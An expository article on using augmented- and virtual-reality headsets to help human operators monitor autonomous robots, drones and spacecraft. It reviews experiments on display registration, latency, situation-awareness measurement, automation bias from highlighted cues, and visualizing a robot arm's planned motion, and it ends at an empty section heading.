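# Augmented-reality and headset displays for monitoring autonomous agents

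## Headset displays, overlays and how awareness is measured

Augmented-reality and virtual-reality headsets are computer displays worn in front of the eyes. Researchers have proposed both for operators who monitor autonomous agents, which are robots, vehicles, spacecraft and AI programs that choose their own next steps towards a goal. These operators now mostly use flat screens (ordinary monitors, tablets and phones, whether the picture on them is 2D or 3D). In *Impacts of 3D visualizations and virtual reality in display designs*, a 2025 experiment on satellite monitoring, Buchner, Rindfuss and colleagues note that supervisors of autonomous systems spend most of their time monitoring and only a small part sending commands.

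Overseeing an autonomous agent means noticing when it starts to go wrong, judging whether its behaviour is acceptable, and stopping or correcting it in time. For example, a warehouse robot might turn towards a person, or a satellite might drift too close to the object it is inspecting. Whether the operator's monitor should be replaced with a headset depends on the kind of headset, what it shows and where, and how carefully anyone checks what the operator has understood.

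### Glass, cameras and computed scenes

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer graphics to the wearer's view of the real surroundings. In an optical see-through headset, such as Microsoft's HoloLens or the Magic Leap 2, the wearer looks through transparent optics that also send graphics into the eye. A video see-through headset, such as the Apple Vision Pro or Meta Quest 3, blocks the direct view and shows live video from its outer cameras on internal screens, with graphics added. Virtual reality (VR) replaces the surroundings with a computer-generated scene, and many video see-through headsets can also do this by leaving out the camera video. Some authors use "mixed reality" to mean AR in which virtual objects keep a fixed place in the room.

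Optical and video see-through headsets fail differently. *The Role of Mixed and Augmented Reality in Medical Visualization*, a 2026 review of displays for surgery, points out that optical see-through headsets preserve the surgeon's direct view even when the overlay disappears, but have a narrow field for the graphics, weaker contrast and sensitivity to calibration. Video see-through gives software control over every pixel, so a virtual object can properly hide a real one, but the wearer depends on the cameras and image processing, and loses sight of the room if the power fails. That matters a great deal to someone standing beside a moving robot. An operator hundreds of kilometres from the agent loses less by wearing a closed headset, mainly the view of the desk and colleagues.

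### Fixing a graphic to the world

A conformal overlay is a graphic that appears fixed to a real object or place. A screen-fixed display stays at one spot in the wearer's view, whatever lies behind it. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, used both in an interface for people working alongside a four-legged robot. The conformal overlays were red arrows on the floor along the next 4.5 metres of the robot's path and a red sphere above the robot, visible even through obstacles. The screen-fixed display was a small round map in the bottom-right corner of the view.

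Conformal graphics need registration, the alignment of virtual objects with real ones. This requires the positions of the headset and the robot, and the relationship between their coordinate systems. Qu and colleagues began with a printed marker that both the headset and the robot could observe, which gave a rough conversion from the robot's map to the headset's. Software then refined the match by repeatedly fitting the headset's 3D scan of the room to the robot's laser scans. An error of a few centimetres in the robot's position can put a floor arrow on the wrong side of a table leg, but it barely moves an icon on a screen-fixed map.

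Delay causes registration errors even when the calibration is perfect. The head keeps turning while the headset computes the image, so the angular error equals the turning speed multiplied by the delay. Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays*, put the delay of modern headsets at 12 to 60 milliseconds. At a moderate turning speed of 50 degrees per second, the error without correction would be 0.6 to 3 degrees, or roughly 5 to 26 centimetres on an object five metres away. Headsets correct much of this error by predicting head movement and shifting the image just before displaying it.

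People notice display delay much more readily in AR than in VR. Penner and colleagues showed 30 people pairs of scenes, one with no effective delay and one with some, and asked which looked steadier as they turned their heads. The average detection threshold was 2.8 milliseconds when virtual spheres hovered over real posts. In an entirely virtual city it was 33.6 milliseconds, excluding five people whose thresholds were beyond the test's range. The virtual city had no real objects, like the posts, against which people could judge movement. A delay that goes unnoticed in a VR control room can therefore make an AR arrow visibly slide across the floor.

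Field of view limits how much of the scene can carry graphics. Snap's June 2026 AR glasses have a field of view of 51 degrees, according to Road to VR's *Snap Reveals Next-gen Specs AR Glasses, Priced at $2,200* (2026). Xreal's Aura glasses reach 70 degrees and the Quest 3 about 110, according to Tom's Guide's *Xreal's Project Aura smart glasses are closer to Meta's Project Orion* (2025). Wearers of optical glasses can still see the room beyond the edge of the display, but the glasses can't show a warning there. Designers therefore add arrows that point to things out of view. These shorten the search, but *Cross-Modal Guidance for Out-of-View Object Search in Simulated Prosthetic Vision* (2026), in its survey of earlier work, notes that they can also draw attention away from the surroundings. This can lead to attentional tunnelling, in which one display holds attention for so long that the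 wearer misses other events.

A headset's resolution limits what the operator can read. It is usually measured in pixels per degree of view, and about 60 matches normal eyesight. In *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2026) list 18 for the Quest 3, about 30 for the Quest Pro and about 55 for the Vision Pro. They had 24 people read eye charts on a phone one metre away, with the naked eye and through each headset's cameras. All three headsets gave worse than normal sharpness, and their ranking did not follow their pixels per degree, so those figures can mislead. Dimmer light (117 lux instead of 572) reduced sharpness in every headset but made no significant difference to the naked eye. Contrast scores fell into a range that counts as visual disability for the Quest Pro in both lights and for the Quest 3 in the dimmer one. Wang and colleagues advise designers not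 to rely on small text, faint edges or colour alone. An operator reading a robot's status light through the headset's cameras would face all of these problems. Text drawn by the headset itself avoids the camera losses but is still subject to the limits of the screen.

### Four changes that arrive together

Replacing a page of telemetry with a headset usually changes several things at once. The new display may show information that the old one lacked, such as the robot's planned path. It may replace numbers and graphs with a 3D scene, or anchor graphics to real places. It may also increase immersion, the degree to which a display surrounds the viewer and stands in for the real place. If operators then do better, any of these four changes could be the reason, and a cheap one, such as showing the planned path on a tablet, might be enough.

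Buchner and colleagues cite an earlier study in which air traffic controllers made fewer errors in VR than with their usual 2D view. The study did not include a 3D view on a flat screen, so we cannot separate the effect of immersion from that of 3D graphics.

The remedy is to compare information-equivalent displays, which carry the same information but present it differently. Buchner and colleagues built three such displays for their satellite task: text and graphs on a monitor, a 3D scene on a monitor, and the 3D scene in a headset. Qu and colleagues showed the same robot data to one group on AR glasses and to another on a phone, because an AR benefit might otherwise have come from extra information.

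| Change of display | Information | 3D graphics | Anchoring to real places | Immersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs on a monitor to a 3D scene on a monitor (Buchner and colleagues) | Same | Added | None | None |
| 3D scene on a monitor to VR (Buchner and colleagues) | Same | Same | None | Added |
| Map on a phone to AR glasses (Qu and colleagues) | Same | Added | Added | None |

Although these experiments gave each group the same information, the displays differed in more than one way. The phone comparison changes both 3D graphics and anchoring, and also frees a hand. In the satellite experiment, people could pan and zoom both 3D scenes but could not interact with the graphs, so the top row of the table reflects a little interactivity as well as the third dimension. Still, these designs rule out the explanation that the results differed because one group received more information.

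### What the operator knows

Most of this research judges a display by the user's situation awareness, as defined in the engineer Mica Endsley's three-level model. Level 1 is perceiving what is present, such as a robot to my left. Level 2 is understanding what it means, such as that the distance between us is shrinking. Level 3 is predicting what comes next, such as that the robot will hit me if I stand still. In *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Moens, Lydon and colleagues (2026) combined 14 systematic reviews covering at least 477 studies. They report that the field has no agreed working definition of situation awareness, and that the levels may oversimplify a process in which expectation and perception continually influence each other. They also counted 38 different measuring tools. Four methods matter most for headset studies.

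**Freeze probes.** In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter stops the task at an unpredictable moment, blanks the display and asks questions with right and wrong answers. Qu and colleagues turned the headset's view white and paused the robot, then asked six questions, one about the robot and one about the surroundings at each of the three levels of awareness. Moens and colleagues report that SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that used it as intended, with real freezes, separate analysis by level or question, and enough participants. These percentages count every missing difference as a failure of SAGAT, though the theory that predicted the difference may have been wrong. The method also suits simulators better than live operations, which can't be paused.

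The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) asks participants questions while the task keeps running and the display stays visible. This is closer to a real control room, where a colleague might ask a question during the work. In the satellite experiment, a beep sounded, the participant said "ready" when the workload allowed, and the experimenter asked one level 2 and one level 3 question, such as whether the satellite was in sunlight or whether it would have enough fuel for its next burn. SPAM normally scores how fast people answer, but Buchner and colleagues scored the share of correct answers because accuracy differed between the displays. Participants can look the answer up and can wait for a quiet moment, so the score partly reflects workload. Only 64% of studies using SPAM found the expected difference, and in six of 15 studies it harmed performance or raised workload. None of the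 11 studies that checked SAGAT for such harm found any.

In spoken callouts, participants announce a value as it passes a set mark. Those monitoring satellites had to call out each 10% step in fuel and battery, and each 15-minute step in the time to the next event, within two seconds. This measures level 1 awareness cleanly, but not the higher levels. Participants also know in advance which numbers to watch, whereas operators facing real faults seldom do.

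**Self-ratings.** With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness after the task. SART is easy to use and does not interrupt the task, but it is by far the weakest of the four methods. According to Moens and colleagues, most studies found no significant correlation between SART and the probe methods. The ratings rise and fall with confidence and workload, and people who happened to succeed tend to overrate their awareness. Self-ratings are also hard to trust because people do not know what they have missed.

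Workload has its own questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version they also go through the 15 possible pairs of these and pick the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. The number of times a person picks an item becomes its weight, from 0 to 5, and the score is

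workload = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆) / 15,

where each r is a rating rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Many studies skip the pairs and report the six ratings separately.

A low workload score is a good sign only if the operator is also aware of what the robots are doing, because someone who has lost track of a robot without noticing may feel little strain. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles, but they treat the two as distinct quantities that need to be measured separately.

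Preference is also an unreliable guide to performance. Penner and colleagues had people catch balls and press buttons while wearing a video see-through headset with different delays. Participants ranked delays of 2 and 14.3 milliseconds about equally, yet they reacted faster at 2. Part of that gain is expected because light reached their eyes about 12 milliseconds sooner. Catching is a more informative test, and in that task the advantage of the shorter delay fell just short of statistical significance in the first experiment (p = 0.08). The mismatch between preference and performance was therefore modest, but preference rankings alone would not have revealed it.

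Situation awareness scores predict task performance only weakly on average. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 678 results from 77 papers, Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.26 between the two, with a plausible range for individual results from −0.15 to 0.60. At that average, awareness accounts for about 7% of the variation in performance. Higher estimates exist, but Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, argue that one prominent synthesis, by Endsley, selected results by statistical significance, which inflates the average. Whichever estimate is right, the useful display experiments measure both awareness and whether people caught the fault.

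### From awareness to oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Monitoring requires that the relevant information be available in time and that the overseer be able to detect it and interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that an action that would address the risk be possible at that moment.

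A headset can help with detection and interpretation, and with availability if it brings in new data. It cannot give an operator permission to stop a robot or ensure that a stop command arrives in time. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A vivid view of the agent might well strengthen that illusion, though this is a guess. Participants in the satellite experiment could not control the spacecraft from any of the three displays, so the experiment tested only monitoring, not intervention.

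Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring as a signal detection task, a way of thinking that psychologists use when people must pick out rare events from noisy evidence. Two rates describe the operator. The hit rate H is the share of real faults that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of normal events that the operator flags by mistake. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") combines them:

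d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A larger d′ means that the operator separates faults from normal events better.

With hypothetical display A, operators catch 70% of faults and raise false alarms on 10% of normal events, so d′ = 0.52 + 1.28, or about 1.81. With hypothetical display B, they catch 85% and raise false alarms on 30%, so d′ = 1.04 + 0.52, or about 1.56. B's operators are worse at telling faults from normal events, and they catch more faults because they sound the alarm more readily. Comparing only the hit rates would therefore make B look like the better display.

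When faults are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones. If 1% of events are faults, then 10,000 events contain 100 faults and 9,900 normal events. Display A yields 70 real alarms and 990 false ones, so about 6.6% of its alarms are real. Display B yields 85 real and 2,970 false, so about 2.8% are real. Display B therefore catches 15 more faults but adds 1,980 false alarms, or 132 per extra fault. That could be worthwhile if a missed fault means a collision and a false alarm means a glance at a camera. But operators with display A could also catch 85% of faults by responding to weaker evidence. If the strength of evidence follows equally wide bell curves for faults and normal events, as is usually assumed, they would raise false alarms on about 22% of normal events, or about 2,180 compared with display B's 2,970.

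## Highlighted targets in a headset, and what happens when the highlight is wrong

A headset can use an arrow or a box to mark the object that its software rates most important, such as a drone with a failing rotor. The operator then finds the object sooner, but also has to decide whether the software picked the right one. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects in an AR headset. People searched best with an arrow that pointed at the target, but when the arrow was wrong, they nearly always followed it.

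### Forty-eight objects and three cues

Fifty-six psychology students wore a HoloLens 2, whose graphics cover 43 degrees of the view horizontally and 29 vertically. They sat facing 48 real objects spread over a half-circle on the floor, tables and shelves. Each object was made of five coloured toy blocks, and many looked alike. At the start of a trial, the headset showed a picture of one object for five seconds. The participant then searched for it, fixed their gaze on the object they had chosen and pressed a button.

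Each person made 12 searches without help and 12 with each of three cues:

- The arrow was green and pointed towards the target's real position however the head turned. It became a circle when the person looked at the target.
- The minimap stayed at one place in the view. It showed all the objects from above, with a yellow box around the target.
- The icon was the picture of the target, which simply stayed on display during the search.

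The cues were always right for half the participants. For the other 28, two of the 12 trials with each cue (17%) were faulty. On those trials the target was missing from the room, and the arrow or minimap marked a lookalike that differed from it in two features, such as colour and shape. Participants were supposed to respond by selecting a plain blue block meaning "not present". This group's instructions included a warning, partly in capitals, that the cues might not be perfectly reliable.

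People chose correctly about 65% of the time without a cue and 89% of the time with a correct arrow. They were also fastest with the arrow, followed by the minimap, while the icon made them slower than no cue. Warden and colleagues report that the arrow saved about 10 seconds and the minimap about 4, but they also report a difference of only 2 or 3 seconds between the two cues, so the exact savings are unclear.

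| Cue | Correct when the cue was right | Correct when the cue was wrong | Time on faulty trials, wrong answer | Time on faulty trials, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 11.3 s | 41.0 s |
| Minimap | Close to the icon | Close to the arrow | 15.0 s | 38.3 s |
| Icon | 80% | 43% | 37.6 s | 52.1 s |

The unreliable arrow still improved accuracy on average. If people get 89% right on ten trials with a correct arrow and 13% right on two with a wrong one, they get about 76% right overall, compared with 65% with no cue. At those accuracies, the arrow would be worse than no cue only if it were correct less than about 68% of the time. But average accuracy is a poor guide for oversight, because the operator is there largely to catch the software's mistakes, and people were right only 13% of the time when the arrow was wrong.

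### Shorter searches that end too soon

Warden and colleagues explain the time savings with an old model of visual search, in which people inspect objects one at a time until they find the target. The average search time is

search time = a + nT/2,

where n is the number of objects, T is the time needed to inspect and reject one of them, and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. The division by two is there because, on average, people find the target halfway through. With 48 objects and T at about 0.4 seconds, the looking around takes 9.6 seconds. A correct arrow leaves only one object to inspect, so the search takes a + T and the person saves about 9 seconds. That agrees with the 10 seconds reported for the arrow, though Warden and colleagues estimated T from the same data, so the agreement is not an independent check.

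With the minimap, people also have only one object to inspect, but they need extra time to match the overhead plan to the view in front of them. With the icon, they still have to do most of the search. At best, an obvious feature such as a large green block lets them skip some objects.

When the arrow is wrong, the person looks at the lookalike first and compares it with a picture they last saw several seconds earlier. If it seems close enough, they select it without examining anything else. Rejecting it takes much longer, because the person has to be satisfied that the target is nowhere in the room. Warden's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, gives the formula a + nT for that case. The person now has to look at all 48 objects, which doubles the scanning time to about 19 seconds. The response times fit this account. People who accepted the lookalike took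 11 seconds, and those who rejected it took 41, though the 41-second figure is based on only about seven responses (13% of 56 faulty trials).

This tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking the evidence behind it is called automation bias. Some of it was sensible here, because following the arrow every time would have scored 83%, more than participants scored either without the arrow or when they chose whether to follow it. The students received no feedback and no special penalty for accepting a lookalike. An operator has more reason to check when accepting one wrong recommendation could cause a collision.

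Warden and colleagues conclude that people follow a cue more blindly the more intuitive it is, and they single out arrows anchored to the real world. Their experiment supports this less well than it seems to. The minimap misled people about as often as the arrow, even though it was fixed to the screen. The icon never pointed at the wrong object; on faulty trials it still showed the true target, which was absent. The comparison of 13% with 43% is therefore between people whom a cue had misdirected and people whom no cue had directed anywhere. A simpler explanation fits the data at least as well: people trust a cue that gives a location, whether or not it is anchored to the world.

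Comparisons with handheld displays provide better evidence that headsets add to the problem. In *Head Up versus Head Down* (2003), Yeh, Merlo and colleagues compared putting information in a helmet-mounted display, which clutters the forward view, with putting it on a handheld one, which makes the user look back and forth. According to Warden and colleagues, people in that study showed more automation bias when the cues were in the headset, and also detected fewer important threats that had no cue.

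Overlays can also do harm by covering things. Warden and colleagues tested this by placing the cues either in the centre of the view or 12.6 degrees lower. The position made no significant overall difference to speed or accuracy. People identified objects on the floor most accurately with the lower cues, which should have got in the way if clutter mattered much. An earlier experiment by the same group, with a larger minimap, had found that clutter hurt performance. Small graphics in a sparse room therefore seem fairly harmless, but we can infer little from this about a view filled with labels for dozens of robots. Warden and colleagues also spaced their objects widely so that the arrow could not seem to point at a neighbour. In a crowded scene, the registration errors of real headsets could make a correct cue seem to point at the wrong object.

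The experimenters scripted the mistakes in this study, and real software might make mistakes that are easier to spot. *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (2024) tested that possibility with 53 people, who searched using AR cues based on YOLOv5, a machine-vision model that recognises objects in images. The cues were 100% accurate for one group and 88.9% accurate for the other. The group with imperfect cues performed much worse, and wrong cues often misled people. Automation bias therefore also occurs when the mistakes aren't carefully chosen lookalikes.

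### The obstacle on the runway

Even a correct cue can be dangerous if it draws attention away from something else in the scene that needs it. Researchers encountered this problem, called attentional tunnelling, in aircraft long before AR headsets were practical. A head-up display projects flight information onto a transparent plate in front of the pilot, who can read it while looking out of the window. The usual alternative is a set of instruments lower in the cockpit.

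In *Cognitive issues in head-up displays*, a NASA study, Fischer, Haines and Price (1980) had eight airline pilots land a simulated Boeing 727 in poor visibility, turbulence and shifting wind. Each pilot flew 18 approaches with a head-up display and 13 with conventional instruments. The pilots kept closer to the correct flight path with the head-up display. But when an obstacle unexpectedly appeared on the runway, they took an average of 4.13 seconds to respond with the display and 1.75 seconds without it. Two of the eight never saw the obstacle through the head-up display. At 130 knots, an aircraft covers about 160 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

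Two of the eight pilots missed the obstacle, but the sample is so small that a 95% confidence interval for the share who would miss it runs from about 3% to 65%. The review *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (de Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) notes that the two sets of instruments also differed in format, so the delay may not have come from laying graphics over the view. Wickens and Long later removed that difference by showing identical symbols head-up and head-down in a high-fidelity simulator. Their pilots were still slower to respond to an unexpected aircraft on the runway when the symbols were head-up.

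Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, combined all the studies they could find that compared head-up and head-down displays of equivalent information. The head-up position was better for most tasks, except keeping to the flight path while cruising and detecting events during the final approach. Detection was worse with head-up displays only when the events were entirely unexpected. This problem is easy to miss in testing, because pilots who have encountered one obstacle on the runway start to look for the next.

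A pilot using a head-up display can look straight at an aircraft and not see it, even though the display is meant to keep the pilot's eyes on the outside world. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the 1970s Ulric Neisser and colleagues superimposed two videos and asked people to follow the action in one of them. Many did not notice a woman with an umbrella walk through the scene. In the 1990s Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people an ordinary video of a basketball being passed, and over half of the viewers who were counting passes missed a person in a gorilla suit. They also found that people missed the unexpected figure more often when the images were transparent and overlapped, which is roughly how graphics in an optical see-through headset look. People attend to objects and events rather than to regions of space, so they may miss one of two things even when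 both appear in the same place.

Conformal graphics may help because they tie the display to the scene. An outline drawn on the real runway belongs to the same object as the runway, so a pilot can attend to both together. Fadden and colleagues found an overall advantage for conformal graphics, but there is at least one exception. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite work in which a conformal "tunnel" drawn along the flight path seemed to make inattentional blindness worse. The tunnel gives very compelling guidance but corresponds to nothing visible outside. Warden and colleagues read the meta-analysis as showing that conformal displays worsen performance particularly for events that they don't show.

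In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (Yeh and Wickens, 2001), 16 military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft while looking for camouflaged targets. Cues marked some of the targets and were either 100% or 75% reliable. In related doctoral research, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (2000), Yeh found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed an unexpected target beside a cued object more often when the cues were partly reliable, presumably because they kept looking around.

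More recent evidence from headsets is weaker. In three experiments for Warden's dissertation, on a wide desktop display, in an AR headset and in VR, people searched for a routine target while watching for a less expected, more important one that never had a cue. Cues made the routine search more efficient on all three displays. The results suggested that people with cues missed the important target more often, but Warden describes this only as a trend.

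### Boxes around hazards for remote drivers

The people in these experiments were mostly searching for things themselves. A remote operator of automated shuttles instead watches video from a vehicle and takes over when it can't handle a situation. In *Evaluation of different HMIs to improve operator hazard perception and user experience*, Srinivasan, Tribulowski and Lindner tested whether highlighting hazards would help such operators. They showed 37 people 15 short videos of real traffic, with no support, with boxes around the hazards, or with boxes and a warning sign. Some hazards appeared suddenly, while others could be anticipated from someone's behaviour or the surroundings. The highlights were added to recorded video, so the study tests highlighting but not the effect of seeing a real street through a headset.

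Participants rated how critical each hazard was and how difficult the task felt. The task felt easier with either kind of highlight than with no support (p = 0.001 for each). Boxes made it feel easier for sudden hazards and for those that someone's behaviour foreshadowed, and the warning sign made it feel easier still for sudden ones. Ratings of criticality did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.61).

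So people found the highlighted scenes easier without judging the hazards to be any more or less serious. That is encouraging for comfort, but neither rating measures whether people detected more hazards or responded sooner. The ratings also can't establish what would happen if the software boxed a harmless cyclist and left out the child behind a parked van. The students with the wrong arrow also had a short and apparently easy search. De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard cite two driving studies in which conformal boxes made people less likely to miss pedestrians or a braking car. Those studies are evidence that highlighting helps people notice the hazards it marks, but they don't establish how it affects whether people notice unmarked ones.

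### Making a wrong highlight easier to catch

An obvious remedy is to show how uncertain the software is. Warden and colleagues in effect tested the crudest version, a general warning before the task, and it helped little. Across the three cues, people who had been warned still answered incorrectly on 77% of the faulty trials. Yeh's results are more hopeful, since actually experiencing unreliable cues seemed to make people focus on them less, though this is not a good reason to design less reliable cues.

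A better version would show the uncertainty of each cue separately, for example with a solid arrow when the software is 95% confident and a dashed one at 60%. None of these experiments tested that. It could only work if the software were less confident when it was wrong, and a lookalike good enough to fool a person may also get a high confidence score from the software. It is also unclear whether the main problem was that participants didn't know the error rate. Warden and colleagues did not measure how reliable participants thought the cues were, so some may have judged the reliability correctly and decided that a 40-second check was not worth the time.

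A softer cue, such as an outline around an area instead of an arrow to a single object, leaves more of the judgement to the operator. In the search model, this would add little search time. If the area held eight of the 48 objects, searching it would take 8 × 0.4 / 2 = 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 0.4 seconds with a precise arrow and 9.6 with no cue. Having to compare several candidates might also help the operator notice a wrong cue, though this is a guess from the model and not a finding.

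Warden's dissertation examined the precision of cues and also combined a general cue, which showed the target's direction, with a precise one at the target. The combination helped most in the AR headset, where targets often lay outside the narrow area that could display graphics and people needed to know which way to turn. It sped up the search but reduced checking, much as the arrow had, and slightly increased automation bias.

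The icon kept the reference picture in view, so people could compare it directly with the object instead of relying on memory. Warden and colleagues think this more careful comparison explains why people were slower with the icon but more accurate on faulty trials. A designer could use an arrow to bring the operator to the object and then show the reference picture beside it for the final check. For a robot inspecting pipes, the picture might be a photograph of the correct valve. The experiment did not test this combination, and operators might stop looking at the picture once the arrow had been right a few dozen times.

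### Highlighting only what the operator has missed

Adaptive highlighting changes how many cues appear rather than how they look. If a display marks every possible problem, operators may start to ignore the alarms. In *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026) therefore trained software to highlight a value only when the operator probably does not know it. Their test case is a flat dashboard for overseeing four delivery drones. Each drone has eight values, such as speed, battery level and whether the rotors work, so the operator has 32 icons to track.

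The training uses a simulated overseer. At each step, the simulator updates the drones and the software chooses which icons to highlight. A model of visual attention, adapted to data from real people doing a monitoring task, then predicts where the overseer is likely to look, and the simulator picks one icon at random according to those probabilities. The simulated overseer learns the current value of that icon and keeps the old values for all the others, which gradually go out of date. The software receives a score after each step:

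score = −(sum of w × |actual value − believed value|) − H × (number of highlights).

Here w is the importance of a value and H is the penalty for showing a highlight. The software uses reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score, to learn when a highlight is worth the penalty.

When a rotor fails, its value drops from 1 to 0, but the simulated overseer still believes it is 1. Klößner and colleagues give rotors a weight of 100, so this mistaken belief adds a penalty of 100 points per step, while each highlight adds 500 per step. Ignoring the discount that such training usually applies to later penalties, a highlight lowers the total penalty only if the overseer would otherwise take more than six times as long to notice the failure. If the overseer's gaze wandered evenly over the 32 icons, it would take 32 steps on average to reach the rotor, so the highlight would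 have to attract it within about five steps.

In one simulated episode, a drone met dangerous winds just as its failed rotor recovered, and the software highlighted the rotor. The simulated overseer looked at the wind speed first and then at the rotor. The software then removed the highlight, even though the wind was still dangerous, because the overseer now knew about both. A fixed rule that highlighted every critical value for five seconds would have kept drawing attention to the wind. In other cases the software showed no highlight when one would probably have helped. Klößner and colleagues say that this can happen if H is too high or if the attention model predicts that people will overlook the highlight.

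They plan to test the system on people but have not yet done so, and their assessment so far is qualitative, with no error rates comparing the learned software with a fixed rule. The main weakness is the assumption that a person who looks at an icon knows its value. The pilots who missed the runway obstacle and the viewers who missed the gorilla show that this assumption is unsafe. An overseer could glance at a failed rotor without noticing the failure, and the software would then remove the highlight. The system also assumes that the displayed values are true, so if a rotor stops but its sensor still reports that it is working, no highlight will appear.

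## Showing where a robot is about to move

A robot's next movement is hard for an operator to see in advance, because it exists only as numbers in a computer until the motors start. People read each other's intentions partly from gaze and posture, but an industrial arm has no face and a drone can fly sideways as easily as forwards. Engineers have tried to signal a robot's intentions with lights and deliberately expressive movements, as Szafir (2019) describes in a review of robot interfaces. With AR, they can instead draw the planned movement where the robot will carry it out.

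### From the planner to the headset

*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to show where a robot arm is about to move, using a Microsoft HoloLens and a Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The robot uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common set of programs that exchange messages over a network. A planning program computes a route for the arm and publishes it as a list of joint angles, each with a time. The headset receives this list wirelessly and uses a 3D model of the robot to work out where every part of the arm will be at each moment.

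Those positions are in the robot's coordinates, and the headset has its own. For each point p, the software calculates

p(headset) = R · p(robot) + t,

where R is a rotation and t is a shift. To find R and t, the wearer "grabs" a life-size virtual robot by hand and moves it until it coincides with the real one.

Any mistake in this step displaces the whole overlay. If the wearer leaves the virtual robot turned by 2 degrees, a point one metre from its base appears about 3.5 centimetres from its true place. That error is enough to make the path look clear when the arm is going to clip a block. The headset's estimate of its position can also drift as the wearer walks, and a single alignment at the start doesn't correct that. Some participants in the experiment described below noticed that the plan did not always line up with the robot.

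The team also had to decide how much of the plan to draw. An animation of the arm was slow to read because people had to watch it several times. A line showing only the hand's path would leave out the elbow, which can also hit things, and drawing every position of the arm would produce a blur. They chose a sparse trail of virtual arms, shaded from light to dark blue to show the direction of movement. They also simplified the arm models because overloading the headset slows its tracking and makes the graphics slip out of place.

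In the full system, the wearer says "plan" to request a route and "move" to approve it. The planner is partly random, so a second request nearly always produces a different route. The arm waits for approval, which gives the wearer time to inspect the plan, but someone could still move a block after approval.

A mobile robot that replans as it moves gives the wearer no such pause. If it travels at one metre per second and the new plan reaches the headset half a second late, the robot covers half a metre while the overlay still shows the old route. The overlay looks as convincing during that time as before. A designer could make the path fade when no update arrives, but that would not help if the robot kept sending updates of a plan it was no longer following.

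### Will the arm hit the blocks?

The experiment first appeared in Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*. Thirty-two people judged whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each saw the same 14 recorded movements with each of three displays, and half of them led to a collision. The blocks partly hid one another, so no single viewpoint was enough.

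- With the HoloLens, people saw the trail of virtual arms over the real table and could walk around it. The real arm stayed still.
- With the monitor, they saw the same trail in a 3D scene and changed the viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard. The blocks appeared as a cloud of points from a depth camera near the robot. The real arm again stayed still.
- With no visualization, they watched the real arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

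| Measure | HoloLens | Monitor | No visualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| d′ | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Time per judgement | 11.95 s | 19.39 s | Not comparable |
| Workload, 0 to 100 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 37.1 |

The headset did better than the monitor on all four measures. Participants took 38% less time with the headset. The 2017 paper reports a 62% reduction, but that figure is the headset's time as a share of the monitor's, and the 2019 version corrects it. Times with the monitor varied widely (standard deviation 19.28 seconds), so a few very slow participants may account for part of the difference.

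This is the best evidence in the field for drawing plans in place, because the monitor showed the plan too. The monitor did not significantly improve accuracy over watching the arm (p = 0.065), so seeing the plan was not enough by itself. But the two displays differed in more than where they drew the plan. People with the headset saw the real blocks, while those with the monitor saw a reconstruction from one camera, which couldn't capture what was behind the front row. Many participants also found the mouse controls cumbersome. A monitor with a complete scan of the table and easier controls might have narrowed the gap.

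However, the poorer view of the blocks partly reflects real use. A monitor usually shows the plan against the robot's own sensor data, so if the sensors miss a block, it is missing from the display too and the path looks clear. With see-through AR, the wearer can compare the plan with the actual table and catch a mistake that the robot can't detect.

Even with the headset, people got more than three of the 14 movements wrong on average. Such errors matter more when collisions are rare. Suppose that 1% of planned movements would cause a collision, and that operators are equally prone to missing collisions and stopping safe movements. At the headset's d′ of 1.79, they would catch about 81% of collisions and wrongly stop about 19% of safe movements. In 10,000 movements, they would prevent 81 collisions and make about 1,840 unnecessary stops. At the monitor's d′ of 0.94, they would prevent 68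 collisions and make about 3,160 unnecessary stops. Real operators would probably become more reluctant to press the button, which would reduce unnecessary stops but let more collisions through. The participants were novices told to work quickly, so trained staff might do better.

### Sharing a workstation with a drone

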